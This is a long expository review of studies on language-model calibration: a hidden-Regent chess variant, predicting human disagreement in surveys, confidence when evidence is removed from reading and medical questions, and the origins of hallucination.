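An opponent's hidden chess piece is like the sketches and the unnamed university's records in that somebody already knows the answer, which isn't true of a future event. Opinions about a vaccine are a harder case because the answers belong to many people who disagree, and it isn't obvious what would count as a correct answer.

### A king that may not be the king

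Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested language models on Regent Chess, a variant he designed. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Regent, which at first is the king. From the fourth turn, a player may make any other piece the Regent, and may switch again after 15 more moves. Switching doesn't use up a turn, and the opponent isn't told about it. A Regent that isn't the king moves like any other piece of its type and may stand on an attacked square. The software logs every switch, so Joshi could check afterwards where the Regent had been on each turn.

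On every turn, the model replied with a move and a separate list of squares where the opponent's Regent might be. It gave a probability for each square and a remainder for all the pieces it hadn't named. Most tests of confidence ask a model to rate an answer it has just given, so there is no separate action to compare with the belief. Joshi acknowledges that asking for the belief in the same reply as the move may affect which move the model chooses.

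The opponent was a simple program with fixed rules that did not depend on the model's beliefs. Joshi compared the model with a uniform guess, which divides the probability equally among the opponent's surviving pieces. If ten are left, each gets 10%. He excluded the opening turns, when the rules guarantee that the king is still the Regent.

### One correct belief in 62 captures

The main model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap Google model, which played 80 games in two batches. In 62 captures, it gave the captured piece at least a 50% chance of being the Regent, but only one of those pieces was (none of 22 in the first batch and one of 40 in the second). If it had given exactly 50% each time and been well calibrated, about 31 would have been the Regent. Over all captures in the first batch, its Brier score was 0.1445, compared with 0.0203 for the uniform guess.

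Captures are a skewed sample, because a piece that is easy to take is less likely to be the Regent. The uniform guess's score of 0.0203 is possible only if at most two or three in a hundred captured pieces were the Regent, whereas a piece chosen at random would be the Regent at least one time in 16. Capturing the Regent also ends the game, so each game can supply only one such capture but any number of others.

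Under the rules, some captures are certain to be wrong. A king that is still the Regent has to get out of check, as in ordinary chess, so a king that can be captured must already have lost its royal status. If Flash-Lite took the king while 70% sure that it was the Regent, it missed a consequence of the rules, which is a different mistake from misjudging hidden information.

A well-calibrated player would allow for how captures are selected, so the selection doesn't excuse the model's confidence. But it does make captures a poor guide to the model's beliefs in general, so Joshi also scored every square the model named on every turn, whether or not it captured anything. Flash-Lite still did worse than the uniform guess, by 0.059 in the first batch and 0.070 in the second, compared with 0.124 at captures.

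Joshi also counted high-confidence captures for four other configurations:

| Model | Correct | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 1.6% | 0.3–8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14.3% | 4.0–39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 | 29.2% | 14.9–49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, longer replies allowed | 4 of 10 | 40.0% | 16.8–68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 50.0% | 21.5–78.5% |

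The samples are too small to rank most of these, and only the difference between Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro is clear. Gemini 3.1 Pro's four right answers out of eight aren't good evidence that it was overconfident, because a model whose 60% confidence is accurate could get that result by chance. Allowing Gemini 3 Flash longer replies seemed to help about as much as switching to a much stronger chess model, but the improvement could also be due to chance.

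Flash-Lite may just be badly calibrated at everything. Joshi notes that it was by far the worst of the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested on ordinary questions. He replies that about 99% of its excess error at captures came from those where it was highly confident, whereas a generally poor model would do badly everywhere. But squaring the errors would produce much of this concentration anyway. A wrong guess at 80% confidence adds 0.64 to the error, while one at 10% adds 0.01, the same as a uniform guess among ten pieces. So the objection stands, and the result is better evidence about Flash-Lite than about hidden information in general.

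### When nobody could have found the piece

Joshi also built reference trackers, programs that estimate where the Regent is, to find out whether the task was possible. None reliably beat the uniform guess once the rules stopped determining the answer, including one that he describes as having full access to the game's internal state, though it evidently didn't read the Regent's location directly. The opponent's choice of piece was fairly predictable: when a transfer had happened, the right piece was among the top three candidates based on public information 83% of the time. But the timing of transfers was close to random, so knowing the likely target was of little use.

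So the experiment shows that Flash-Lite was confident when it had no good reason to be, but it can't show that the model failed to work out something it should have known. A player who can't beat a uniform guess should spread the probability over many pieces, and so would rarely be 50% confident in any of them.

A model can also win while its belief is wrong, and a test that recorded only wins and losses would miss the error. In one game, Flash-Lite gave a 70% probability that the Regent was on one square and 20% that it was on another. It then captured a piece on a third square, to which it had given no probability, for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece was the Regent, and the model won.

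This was typical in that most captures had little to do with the stated belief. Among 91 captures where the model had named at least two candidate squares, it took a piece on one of them only 26% of the time, close to the 29% Joshi would expect if moves and beliefs were unrelated. This may still be rational, because capturing a queen is usually worthwhile whether or not it is the Regent. But a model that was confident when it captured a piece didn't necessarily capture it because of that confidence. Whether a model is well calibrated is a separate question from whether it acts on its beliefs.

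The models sometimes failed to report usable beliefs. In real games, only 61% of Flash-Lite's replies contained both a valid move and a valid set of probabilities, compared with 89% when Joshi showed it isolated positions. The rate fell as games went on, and faster than in ordinary chess with the same reply format. With its reasoning switched off, DeepSeek V4 Flash played only legal moves, at about a twenty-eighth of the cost, but under 4% of its belief reports were usable. Joshi calls this the worst belief quality he tested, although badly formatted reports don't show that the model's beliefs were false.

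### What counts as right when people disagree

Suppose 60 of 100 people choose answer A and 40 choose B, and a model says it is 95% confident in A. Whether this is a good answer depends on the question. If the model is predicting what one randomly chosen person said, its expected Brier score is

$$0.6(1-0.95)^2 + 0.4(0.95)^2 = 0.3625,$$

and a confidence of 60% would have scored 0.24, the best possible. If the model is predicting the most common answer, 95% is much better than 60%. If it is predicting how the whole group divides, 95% is 35 percentage points off.

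| What the model is predicting | 95% for A | 60% for A |
|---|---|---|
| One random person's answer (Brier score) | 0.3625 | 0.24 |
| The most common answer (Brier score) | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| The split (error in percentage points) | 35 | 0 |

Good guesses about individuals can also give an inaccurate picture of the group. If the model has no information that distinguishes the 100 people, its best guess for each is A. That gets 60 people right but predicts a unanimous population. If it instead answers A for a random 60 and B for the rest, it matches the 60–40 split but gets only about 52 people right.

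*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) reports this kind of conflict in real data. Three models predicted what 340 Americans had said about vaccines from six facts about each person, such as age and party. For confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, a more formal prompt improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individuals but made its overall distribution of answers less accurate. The improvement in agreement is an average over prompts that placed party in different positions.

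The models also predicted too few neutral answers. A quarter of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe, but the models predicted this answer for at most 5% of them. GPT-5.4 mini predicted that everyone would agree, while Claude predicted that 34% would disagree, when only 4% did. A simple statistical model using the same six facts did better on most measures, though it had the advantage of learning from other respondents' answers.

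No method could predict every individual perfectly. As *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) points out, the same person may answer a question differently on another day.

### Confidence when economists are divided

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared the answers of 15 models with the most common answer from a panel of leading economists. The panel had already voted on 885 propositions, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For each proposition, the models picked an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. GPT-5.2 averaged 67% confidence and matched the economists' most common answer 64% of the time. Grok 4.1 averaged 84% and matched it 45% of the time. All 15 models were overconfident on average, by between 4 and 39 percentage points.

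A model that recognised disagreement among economists should be less confident when their votes are more spread out. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by about 12 points for each half-point increase in the standard deviation of the votes, and Grok 4.1's fell by less than 4. Two models also gave the same answer 69% of the time, compared with 39% for two economists, so asking several models and counting the votes would make economists seem to agree more than they do.

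Thirteen of the 15 models had better calibration, measured by ECE, than the economists themselves. But the economists were giving their own views, not guessing the most popular one, so an economist who confidently held a minority view counted as miscalibrated even if that view was correct. The same problem affects the models, because they were prompted to answer as an expert economist, not to predict the panel's answers. A model's confidence in its own answer could be high even if it would have correctly predicted that many economists disagree.

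### Asking for the whole split

A clearer method is to ask a model directly what share of people would give each answer. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) did this with 20 collections of survey answers, moral dilemmas and other choices. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one only as accurate as dividing people equally among the options scores 0. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. An equal division can be hard to beat when opinion is close. In the 60–40 example, it is off by only 10 points.

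Training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot seems to make it better at predicting survey answers when people agree and worse when they don't. Hu and colleagues compared 13 pairs of models before and after this training. The benefit was up to 40 points on the most one-sided questions and disappeared at a level of disagreement equivalent to a 76–24 split between two options. When people disagreed more than that, the chatbots did worse. The researchers read the raw models' predictions from token probabilities but had the chatbots write theirs down, so some of the difference may come from how the predictions were collected.

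Survey questions often divide people within a country. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examined one international collection of opinion surveys and found that, for 57% of the combinations of question and country, no answer had more than 60% support.

Newer models haven't obviously fixed this. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six models answered eight two-option questions in the roles of 640 invented people. GPT-6 Sol's totals differed from the real shares by an average of 31 points, compared with 30 for the much older GPT-4.1 mini and 23 for the best model. Some of the error may arise because the models gave only one answer per person. If they chose the likeliest answer each time, the totals would show too much agreement.

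Agreement among a model's repeated answers is also a poor estimate of agreement among people, because repeatedly asking one model is more like repeatedly asking one person than asking many people. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, asked people how likely one event was to follow another, such as crops dying after a drought. At least 25 people rated each of 210 pairs from 0 to 100, and each of eight reasoning models rated every pair 30 times. The models rarely gave ratings near the middle, and their repeated ratings almost never varied as much as people's did.

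### The effect of reasoning training

Reasoning models learn largely from maths and coding problems with one correct answer, which might make them worse at recognising when a question has several defensible answers. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* by comparing DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models with ordinary chat models built from the same base models. The models estimated what share of people would apply a label such as "hate speech" or "positive emotion" to a text.

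The table shows the average errors on items where between a third and a half of the people who labelled them held the minority view. The prompts for these results contained no worked examples.

| Average error in percentage points | Chat model, answering at once | Chat model, reasoning step by step | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot replies | 27 | 20 | 24 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 21 | 22 |
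| Positive emotion | 29 | 24 | 26 |
| Negative emotion | 28 | 22 | 26 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 22 | 19 | 25 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that reasoning training harms the prediction of disagreement. The reasoning models did worse than chat models that reasoned step by step on all five tasks, but better than chat models that answered immediately on four of the five. Reasoning itself therefore seems to help, and the special training seems to remove some of the benefit. When the prompt included worked examples, however, the reasoning models did worse than the chat models that answered immediately on four tasks. Having the reasoning models reason for longer improved their results little.

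In a sample of cases where two of the models disagreed, the reasoning model usually assumed that everyone would apply the labelling guidelines the same way, while the chat model took more account of people's different backgrounds.

Always answering 50% on these items would be off by at most 17 points, which is less than every average error in the table. The comparison is unfair to the models, because they weren't told that the researchers had selected items on which respondents were divided, but it does show how often they predicted agreement that wasn't there.

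Hu and colleagues found that extra reasoning had almost no effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it reasoned first, while o4-mini's rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort. These experiments varied how much a model reasoned, not how it had learned to reason, so they don't contradict the finding about training.

### Teaching models to expect disagreement

The most direct remedy is to train models on human answers. Ni and colleagues trained a small model on thousands of labels from real people. On four tasks, its average error on the divided items was 9 to 15 points, better than any of the large models, but on hate speech it was 25. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that three of four small models gave survey answers that were much too uniform, and that training on human responses brought their variety closer to that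 of real populations.

Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, train a model's stated confidence directly. The model labels a text, for example as sarcastic or not, explains its choice and states its confidence. Part of its reward is one minus the gap between that confidence and the share of people who chose the same label. In the 60–40 example, 95% confidence in A would earn 0.65 and 60% would earn 1. They report that this brought the model's confidence closer to human disagreement without making its choice of label worse.

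The human shares in such datasets are rough estimates because most texts have only three to six labels. If 60% of a population would choose A, a panel of five people will split 4–1 or 5–0, in either direction, about 42% of the time. A model that correctly predicted 60% would look wrong on many of those items.

### Guessing survey answers and rating the guesses

The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models* describes a study by the psychologist Don Moore, who also worked on the LifeEval test with Michael and colleagues. People and models guess others' survey answers in the style of *Family Feud*, the American game show in which contestants try to name the most popular replies. They then estimate their own performance and that of other players. No model in the studies above had to guess what people said and then judge how well it guessed.

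Moore's design separates three kinds of overconfidence. Suppose a player gets five answers right and everyone else averages six. If she thinks she got seven right, she has overestimated her score. If she also thinks the others averaged six, she has overplaced herself, because she believes she beat them when she did worse. Overprecision is being too sure of a belief, whether or not the belief is too flattering. She would show it if she were certain that her score was between six and eight.

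A separate study, *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026), tests for overprecision by checking whether a reported range of possibilities is narrower than the true one. If real values lie an average of 10 points from the centre and a model's distribution puts them 4 points away, the model is too certain, even if its centre is exactly right.

The platform collects researchers' predictions of a study's outcome before the results come out. Predictions for the survey-guessing study closed on 30 November 2026, and Moore has not yet published results for either study.

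## Removing evidence from reading questions and medical cases

Comparing a model's confidence across football games, hidden chess pieces and opinions about vaccines can't isolate the effect of missing evidence, because these topics differ in many other ways. A more direct experiment keeps the question the same, removes some of the evidence, and compares the fall in confidence with the fall in accuracy. If removing a paragraph lowers accuracy from 90% to 30%, a well-calibrated model's confidence should also fall by about 60 points, and if removing it doesn't affect accuracy, confidence shouldn't change either.

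### Shortening 400 passages

Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, ran this experiment with 400 paragraphs, each with one question, from SQuAD, a set of reading questions whose answers are short phrases in an accompanying paragraph. GPT-4o-mini received the question with the whole paragraph, with the first 50%, 30% or 10% of it, or with no paragraph. In each condition it answered ten times in one to three words, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.

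The idea comes from multiple imputation, in which statisticians fill gaps in a dataset several times with plausible values. The spread of the results shows how much uncertainty the gaps cause. Van Buuren treats each of the model's ten answers as one way of filling the gap, so the answers should vary more as the paragraph gets shorter.

Van Buuren's most striking result concerns 148 questions that depended on the paragraph. He included only questions that had ten identical, correct answers with the full paragraph, so accuracy and sample agreement (the share of the ten answers that matched the most common one) both started at 100%. Without the paragraph, accuracy fell to 5% and agreement fell to 52%.

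The selection rules affect both figures. They required accuracy to drop by at least 60 points, which partly guaranteed the low accuracy. They also required the answers to vary without the paragraph, which excluded any question where nine or ten answers matched. The 52% therefore leaves out the cases where agreement was most misleading. It also depends on the randomness setting, because more randomness would make the answers vary more even with the same information.

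### Response entropy and the Super Bowl

Van Buuren argues that response entropy is a better measure of uncertainty than sample agreement. If a fraction $p_k$ of the answers are of kind $k$, response entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Entropy is 0 when all ten answers are the same and 2.30 when all ten are different. Sample agreement counts only the most common answer, while entropy also depends on how the others are spread. If the answers form two matching groups of five, agreement is 50% and entropy is 0.69. If five answers match and the other five are all different, agreement is still 50% but entropy is 1.50.

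Three questions about one paragraph on Super Bowl 50 illustrate the patterns he found. GPT-4o-mini answered all three correctly with the paragraph.

- **Memorised.** Asked which team represented the AFC, the model always answered "Denver Broncos", with or without the paragraph. It had evidently learned this in training.
- **Consistently wrong.** Asked what "AFC" stands for, it answered "American Football Conference" with the paragraph and "Asian Football Confederation" every time without it. Entropy was zero in both cases.
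- **Uncertain.** Asked about the game's theme, it answered "Golden anniversary" with the paragraph. Without it, the five answers that van Buuren prints include "Celebration of Champions" twice and three others once each, for an agreement of 40% and an entropy of 1.33.

The model's interpretation in the second example is plausible, because without the paragraph nothing in the question points to American football, and the Asian Football Confederation is a real organisation. Removing the paragraph made the question ambiguous as well as taking away the evidence for its answer. The model's mistake was to settle on one interpretation every time.

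Of the 400 questions, 54 were memorised, 41 were consistently wrong and 175 were uncertain. On the other 130, the model didn't get all ten answers right even with the full paragraph. Without the paragraph, the model gave the same answer every time on the 95 memorised or consistently wrong questions. Its answers to these questions had zero entropy, but its accuracy was only 57%.

The evidence that entropy works better than agreement is modest. Van Buuren tested how well each measure predicted accuracy from question to question. The largest gap in any of his comparisons came with half the paragraph, when entropy explained 24.3% of the variance in accuracy and agreement explained 18.6%. Both measures summarise the same ten answers, so neither can reveal an error that the model repeats every time.

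Entropy also isn't a probability. An entropy of 1.33 can show that one answer is less certain than another, but checking its calibration requires converting it to a percentage first. Van Buuren didn't ask the model how confident it was, so his results don't show whether its stated confidence would have fallen by the right amount.

### Errors that repeat every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers to trivia and science questions, counting an error as consistent if a model's usual answer and 15 randomly sampled ones all had the same meaning. They tested how well semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before measuring their spread, detected errors. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 when wrong answers varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54, about chance or worse, when they were consistent.

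The definition nearly guarantees this failure, because consistent errors never vary and right answers can't vary less than that. The result for P(True), which uses the model's own judgement of whether its answer is true, is more informative. Its AUROC on the same errors was between 0.53 and 0.75, so the models had some information about these errors that repeated answers didn't reveal. Larger models made fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors.

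Checking answers against a second model can help catch consistent errors. On questions that the open model Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake only 9.6% of the time. This check is probably weaker for hidden answers, because different models may make the same plausible guess, as they often did in the comparison with leading economists.

Chatbot training may make the problem worse. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five raw text predictors with their chatbot versions on about 22,000 factual questions. They counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The raw models gave between 38 and 104 such answers each, and the chatbots between 560 and 2,061. When the researchers sampled the chatbots' answers to these questions ten more times, 68% of the errors came back identical every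 time. Some repetition is unavoidable, since an answer with such high token probabilities will usually come up again.

Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 in the raw models to 0.51 in the chatbots. The 0.51 is hard to reconcile with the high scores Tan and colleagues found for chatbots whose errors varied, unless nearly all the chatbot errors in Huang and colleagues' study were consistent.

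### Stated confidence with and without evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to answer science, trivia and arithmetic questions and state their confidence, with and without supporting evidence. For arithmetic, the evidence was an explanation of how to reach the answer. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy and confidence fell without the evidence.

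| Model and questions | Accuracy with evidence | Accuracy without | Fall in accuracy | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, science | 91.5% | 73.0% | 18.5 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 96.0% | 94.0% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 97.0% | 24.0% | 73.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-3.5, science | 84.1% | 67.0% | 17.1 | 9.2 |
| GPT-3.5, trivia | 87.9% | 84.6% | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 95.1% | 7.8% | 87.3 | 25.8 |

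Confidence fell in all six cases, but it fell much less than accuracy did on science and especially on arithmetic. On trivia, GPT-4o's accuracy and confidence both fell by 2 points. On arithmetic, its accuracy fell by 73 points and its confidence by 7, which left it 92% confident in answers that were right 24% of the time. GPT-3.5's confidence fell too far on trivia and not nearly far enough on arithmetic.

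The arithmetic result probably exaggerates the problem. GPT-4o can solve most of these questions if it writes out its working, so the low accuracy suggests that the prompt made it answer immediately. Its confidence may have been about right for such questions in general but wrong for answers given without working. Both models are also old, and Kim and colleagues used only 200 questions of each type for GPT-4o.

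They also tested whether confidence responds to the quality of the evidence. For each science question, they wrote pairs of passages that both contained the right answer. One might cite an authoritative source and the other an anonymous post, or one might describe a controlled experiment and the other a casual observation. Stated confidence was higher with the stronger passage, but in some comparisons the weaker source or the vaguer passage led to more right answers.

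Kim and colleagues count this as a calibration problem, and on their questions it is one, because their anonymous posts always contained the right answer. Real anonymous posts are sometimes wrong, so it is sensible for a model to trust them less.

### Medical questions with no right option

Two medical studies from August 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about missing information. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) found that models stay confident when they should abstain. The researchers replaced the correct option in 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted any other choice as an error.

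| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Confidence, original question | Confidence, right option removed | Wrong with over 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 90.9% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 90.1% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 80.9% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 90.8% | 97.0% | 82.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 98.7% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

(The last column is a share of all 500 questions. Llama's figures don't add up, because the paper also gives its total share of wrong answers as 79.8%, less than the share that were wrong with high confidence.)

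GPT-5 abstained about half as often as GPT-4o, but its confidence fell the most, by 12 points. Only 23% of its wrong answers came with more than 80% confidence, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. Using GPT-5's confidence to decide which answers to check would catch most of its errors, but waiting for it to abstain would miss most of them. The average confidence figures are a little hard to interpret because they include cases where a model was rightly confident in choosing "insufficient information".

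The larger problem is that the experiment removes the correct answer from the options but leaves the evidence in place. Suppose a question asks which vitamin prevents scurvy and offers vitamins A, D and K and "insufficient information". The question contains enough information to answer it, but vitamin C isn't on the list. The natural reply is "none of these", which the models couldn't choose. Some of the low abstention rates may therefore reflect a literal reading of "insufficient information". Even so, Mistral should not have been almost certain of its wrong answers.

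In a second experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues left the questions and options intact and added warnings, the strongest of which said that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. Confidence hardly changed, falling from 80.9% to 79.8% for GPT-5 and from 90.9% to 89.5% for GPT-4o. The researchers treat this as a failure to account for uncertainty, but they hadn't removed any information, and accuracy hardly changed either. The models therefore weren't wrong to keep their confidence steady, although four of the five were too confident from the start.

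### Deleting facts about the patient

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini find and delete the details needed to answer medical exam questions. They tested models with and without an option to abstain. To measure uncertainty, they calculated how many answer options a model would have to list for the right one to be among them 90% of the time. Deleting the details lengthened these lists less than adding the abstention option did.

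An extra option gives a model one more thing to list, so its list would get somewhat longer even if the model were no less sure about the medicine. This result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the format affected the models more than the facts did.

Human reviewers judged that abstaining was appropriate in 77.6% of a sample of the shortened questions. The model abstained in 13.2% of the cases where it was appropriate, and 71.4% of all its abstentions were justified. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily, but abstaining at random would have been justified 77.6% of the time, so the abstentions show no sign of being well chosen. The percentages fit a sample of 49 cases with seven abstentions, five of them justified. That is too few to tell whether the model chooses well when to abstain, but it is much clearer that the model seldom abstains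 when it should.

### Alzheimer's or depression

The second August study is more favourable to the models. For *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 short descriptions of invented patients whose memory problems came from either a probable Alzheimer-type disorder or depression. The evidence pointed strongly or moderately to one diagnosis, or was evenly balanced. The cases also differed in clarity, with a third clear, a third containing some conflicting findings, and a third missing important information, such as cognitive tests or a relative's account. Nazzal gave GPT-4.1-nano each case in three prompt formats, and the model chose a diagnosis and stated its confidence.

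Missing information lowered confidence by 4.8 points after Nazzal adjusted for the strength of the evidence. The unadjusted drop was larger, because leaving out findings also tends to weaken the remaining evidence. The table shows his average results for the cases that had a right answer, with 36 trials in each row.

| Evidence | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 83.9% |
| Some information missing | 94.4% | 73.2% |
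| Some findings conflicting | 86.1% | 78.1% |

When information was missing, confidence fell by 10.7 points and accuracy by 5.6, so confidence fell more than it needed to, if anything. When findings conflicted, accuracy fell by 13.9 points and confidence by 5.8. But the accuracy figures rest on very few errors, two with missing information and five with conflicting findings, and in each condition they all came from the same three patients.

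All five errors with conflicting findings were in cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer's and some signs of depression. The model was right in four of these nine trials, with an average confidence of 73%. It made no errors when moderate evidence for depression came with some signs of Alzheimer's. This looks more like a leaning towards depression than a general inability to handle conflicting findings.

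Nazzal reports that conflicting findings caused no significant fall in confidence after the adjustment for strength (p = 0.94). This can be reasonable, because the right probability depends mainly on the balance of the findings. If four findings favour one diagnosis and two equally strong ones favour the other, the probability may be the same as for a patient with two favourable findings and none against. The model's error was to misjudge the balance for one group of patients without becoming less confident about them.

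It is also hard to tell whether the model was underconfident on the other cases. The patients are invented, so the "right" diagnosis is the one that Nazzal's scoring of the findings favours. If the evidence in a description favours Alzheimer's only moderately, perhaps 75% of real patients like that would have it. A model that always picked the favoured diagnosis with 75% confidence would be well calibrated for those patients, but would look 25 points underconfident on this test. The same problem affects the result for GPT-5.5, which got every case with a right answer correct at an average confidence of 79%.

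The evenly balanced cases avoid this problem. When the evidence supports two diagnoses equally, confidence in either should be about 50%, unless one is much more common. GPT-4.1-nano's confidence averaged 70% when the evidence was clear but balanced, and 64% when information was also missing. Its confidence was much too high even though, in all these cases, it correctly identified the evidence as inadequate when asked separately whether it needed more information.

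The two August studies disagree less than their titles suggest. In both, OpenAI's models became less confident when something was missing. Their confidence fell too little when the right option was removed and when the evidence was balanced, but not in Nazzal's other cases with missing information. The exceptions were the two small open models that Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested, which became more confident.

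### Passages that conflict or don't help

Search engines often return pages that disagree. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave two small open models a passage with the right answer, either alone or with two others. When the two extra passages supported a wrong answer, the models' calibration worsened sharply, but their average confidence stayed about the same. They tended to commit to one of the answers as if the passages agreed.

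Kim and colleagues found similarly steady confidence in GPT-4o, but its accuracy fell much less. When they added false sentences to the correct evidence on science questions, accuracy fell from 91.5% to 90.5% and confidence from 98.6% to 97.7%. They added one false sentence for every two true ones, whereas Liu and colleagues gave models two misleading passages for every good one. Steady confidence was appropriate for GPT-4o because it could still find the right answer.

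GPT-4o was slightly less accurate on science when all the evidence was false than when it had no evidence (67.5% versus 73.0%). Its confidence was lower by almost the same amount (87.5% versus 92.5%), so confidence exceeded accuracy by about 20 points in both conditions.

Liu and colleagues found that irrelevant passages raised confidence when added to a good one, while Kim and colleagues found that irrelevant text lowered GPT-4o's confidence when they gave the model nothing else. This difference in setup may explain the opposite results. The small models that Liu and colleagues tested may become more confident when they have more text, as long as some of it is useful. The added confidence is still unjustified, because the extra passages contained no evidence about the answer.

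### When an incomplete passage is enough

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Sufficient Context* that a model shouldn't always lose confidence when the text it needs is missing. They call a passage sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to say which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the passage adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

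The study used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort questions from three collections by whether the accompanying passage contained enough information to answer them. Gemini's judgments were 93% accurate on a set labelled by hand. The stronger models still correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient passages. Often they had already learned the answer in training, and GPT-4o got 48% of the questions in one collection right with no passage at all. Some questions could be guessed because they had only two possible answers, such as which of two bands has more members. In other cases the passage supplied one missing fact and the model had learned the rest in training, or Gemini had mislabelled the passage.

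On the hand-labelled set, which the researchers deliberately made difficult, incomplete passages were much less useful. The models answered 8% to 23% of those questions correctly and abstained on 50% to 73%. When GPT-4o answered, it was right 12 times out of 20, compared with 5 out of 26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The right average confidence would therefore have been about 60% for GPT-4o's answers and 19% for Gemini's, even though both models had equally incomplete text.

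Van Buuren's rule that uncertainty should grow with the amount of missing information therefore applies only to information that the model doesn't already have and can't infer. GPT-4o-mini was right to stay confident about the Denver Broncos without the paragraph. An outsider can't tell from the shortened text alone how much confidence is justified, so they have to measure the model's accuracy with that text.

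Supplying text can also make models too willing to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without any passages and on 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 19%. Joren and colleagues suspect that any context makes the models more confident. But these figures seem to come from a collection in which 77% of the passages contained enough information to answer the question, so most of Gemini's change was justified.

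Joren and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence already reflects missing information. They trained a simple statistical model to predict wrong answers from either the model's confidence alone or its confidence plus a label for whether the passage was sufficient. If confidence had fully reflected the gaps in the text, the label would have added nothing. On one collection, adding the label raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on the questions it answered by more than 5 percentage points when it answered about 70% of them. The gain was more than 10 points for the open model Gemma 2 27B when it answered only the questions with the lowest predicted risk of error. The label made no difference for Gemma on a harder collection, where the model was right only 18% of the time.

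## A stranger's birthday and why training rewards guessing

Shortening a passage removes evidence a model could have used, but a model asked for a stranger's birthday may never have had any. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

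The researchers call plausible false statements like these hallucinations, and they explain them in terms of two stages of training. Pretraining on next-word prediction produces a base model, which can continue a text but isn't yet a chatbot. In post-training, developers show the model good answers and reward replies that score well. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces the guesses, and that the tests used afterwards, which developers care about, give developers little reason to remove them.

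### Telling true statements from false ones

Base models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, but birthdays follow no pattern. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, illustrates the difference with pet photos. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it can't learn to tell a pet's birthday from a photo, no matter how many photos it trains on.

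To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with judging whether statements are true. They imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are false ones picked at random. A base model can take this test without further training, by marking a statement as true if the model's probability for it is above a cutoff. There are 364 wrong dates for every birthday, so the cutoff for birthdays is 1/364. The theorem then says

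$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} \;-\; \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \delta.$$

Here err is the share of the model's own answers that are false, and err_test is the share of test items it misclassifies. For a question $c$, $|V_c|$ is the number of valid replies and $|E_c|$ the number of false ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to replies above the cutoff and how often those replies occur in the training text.

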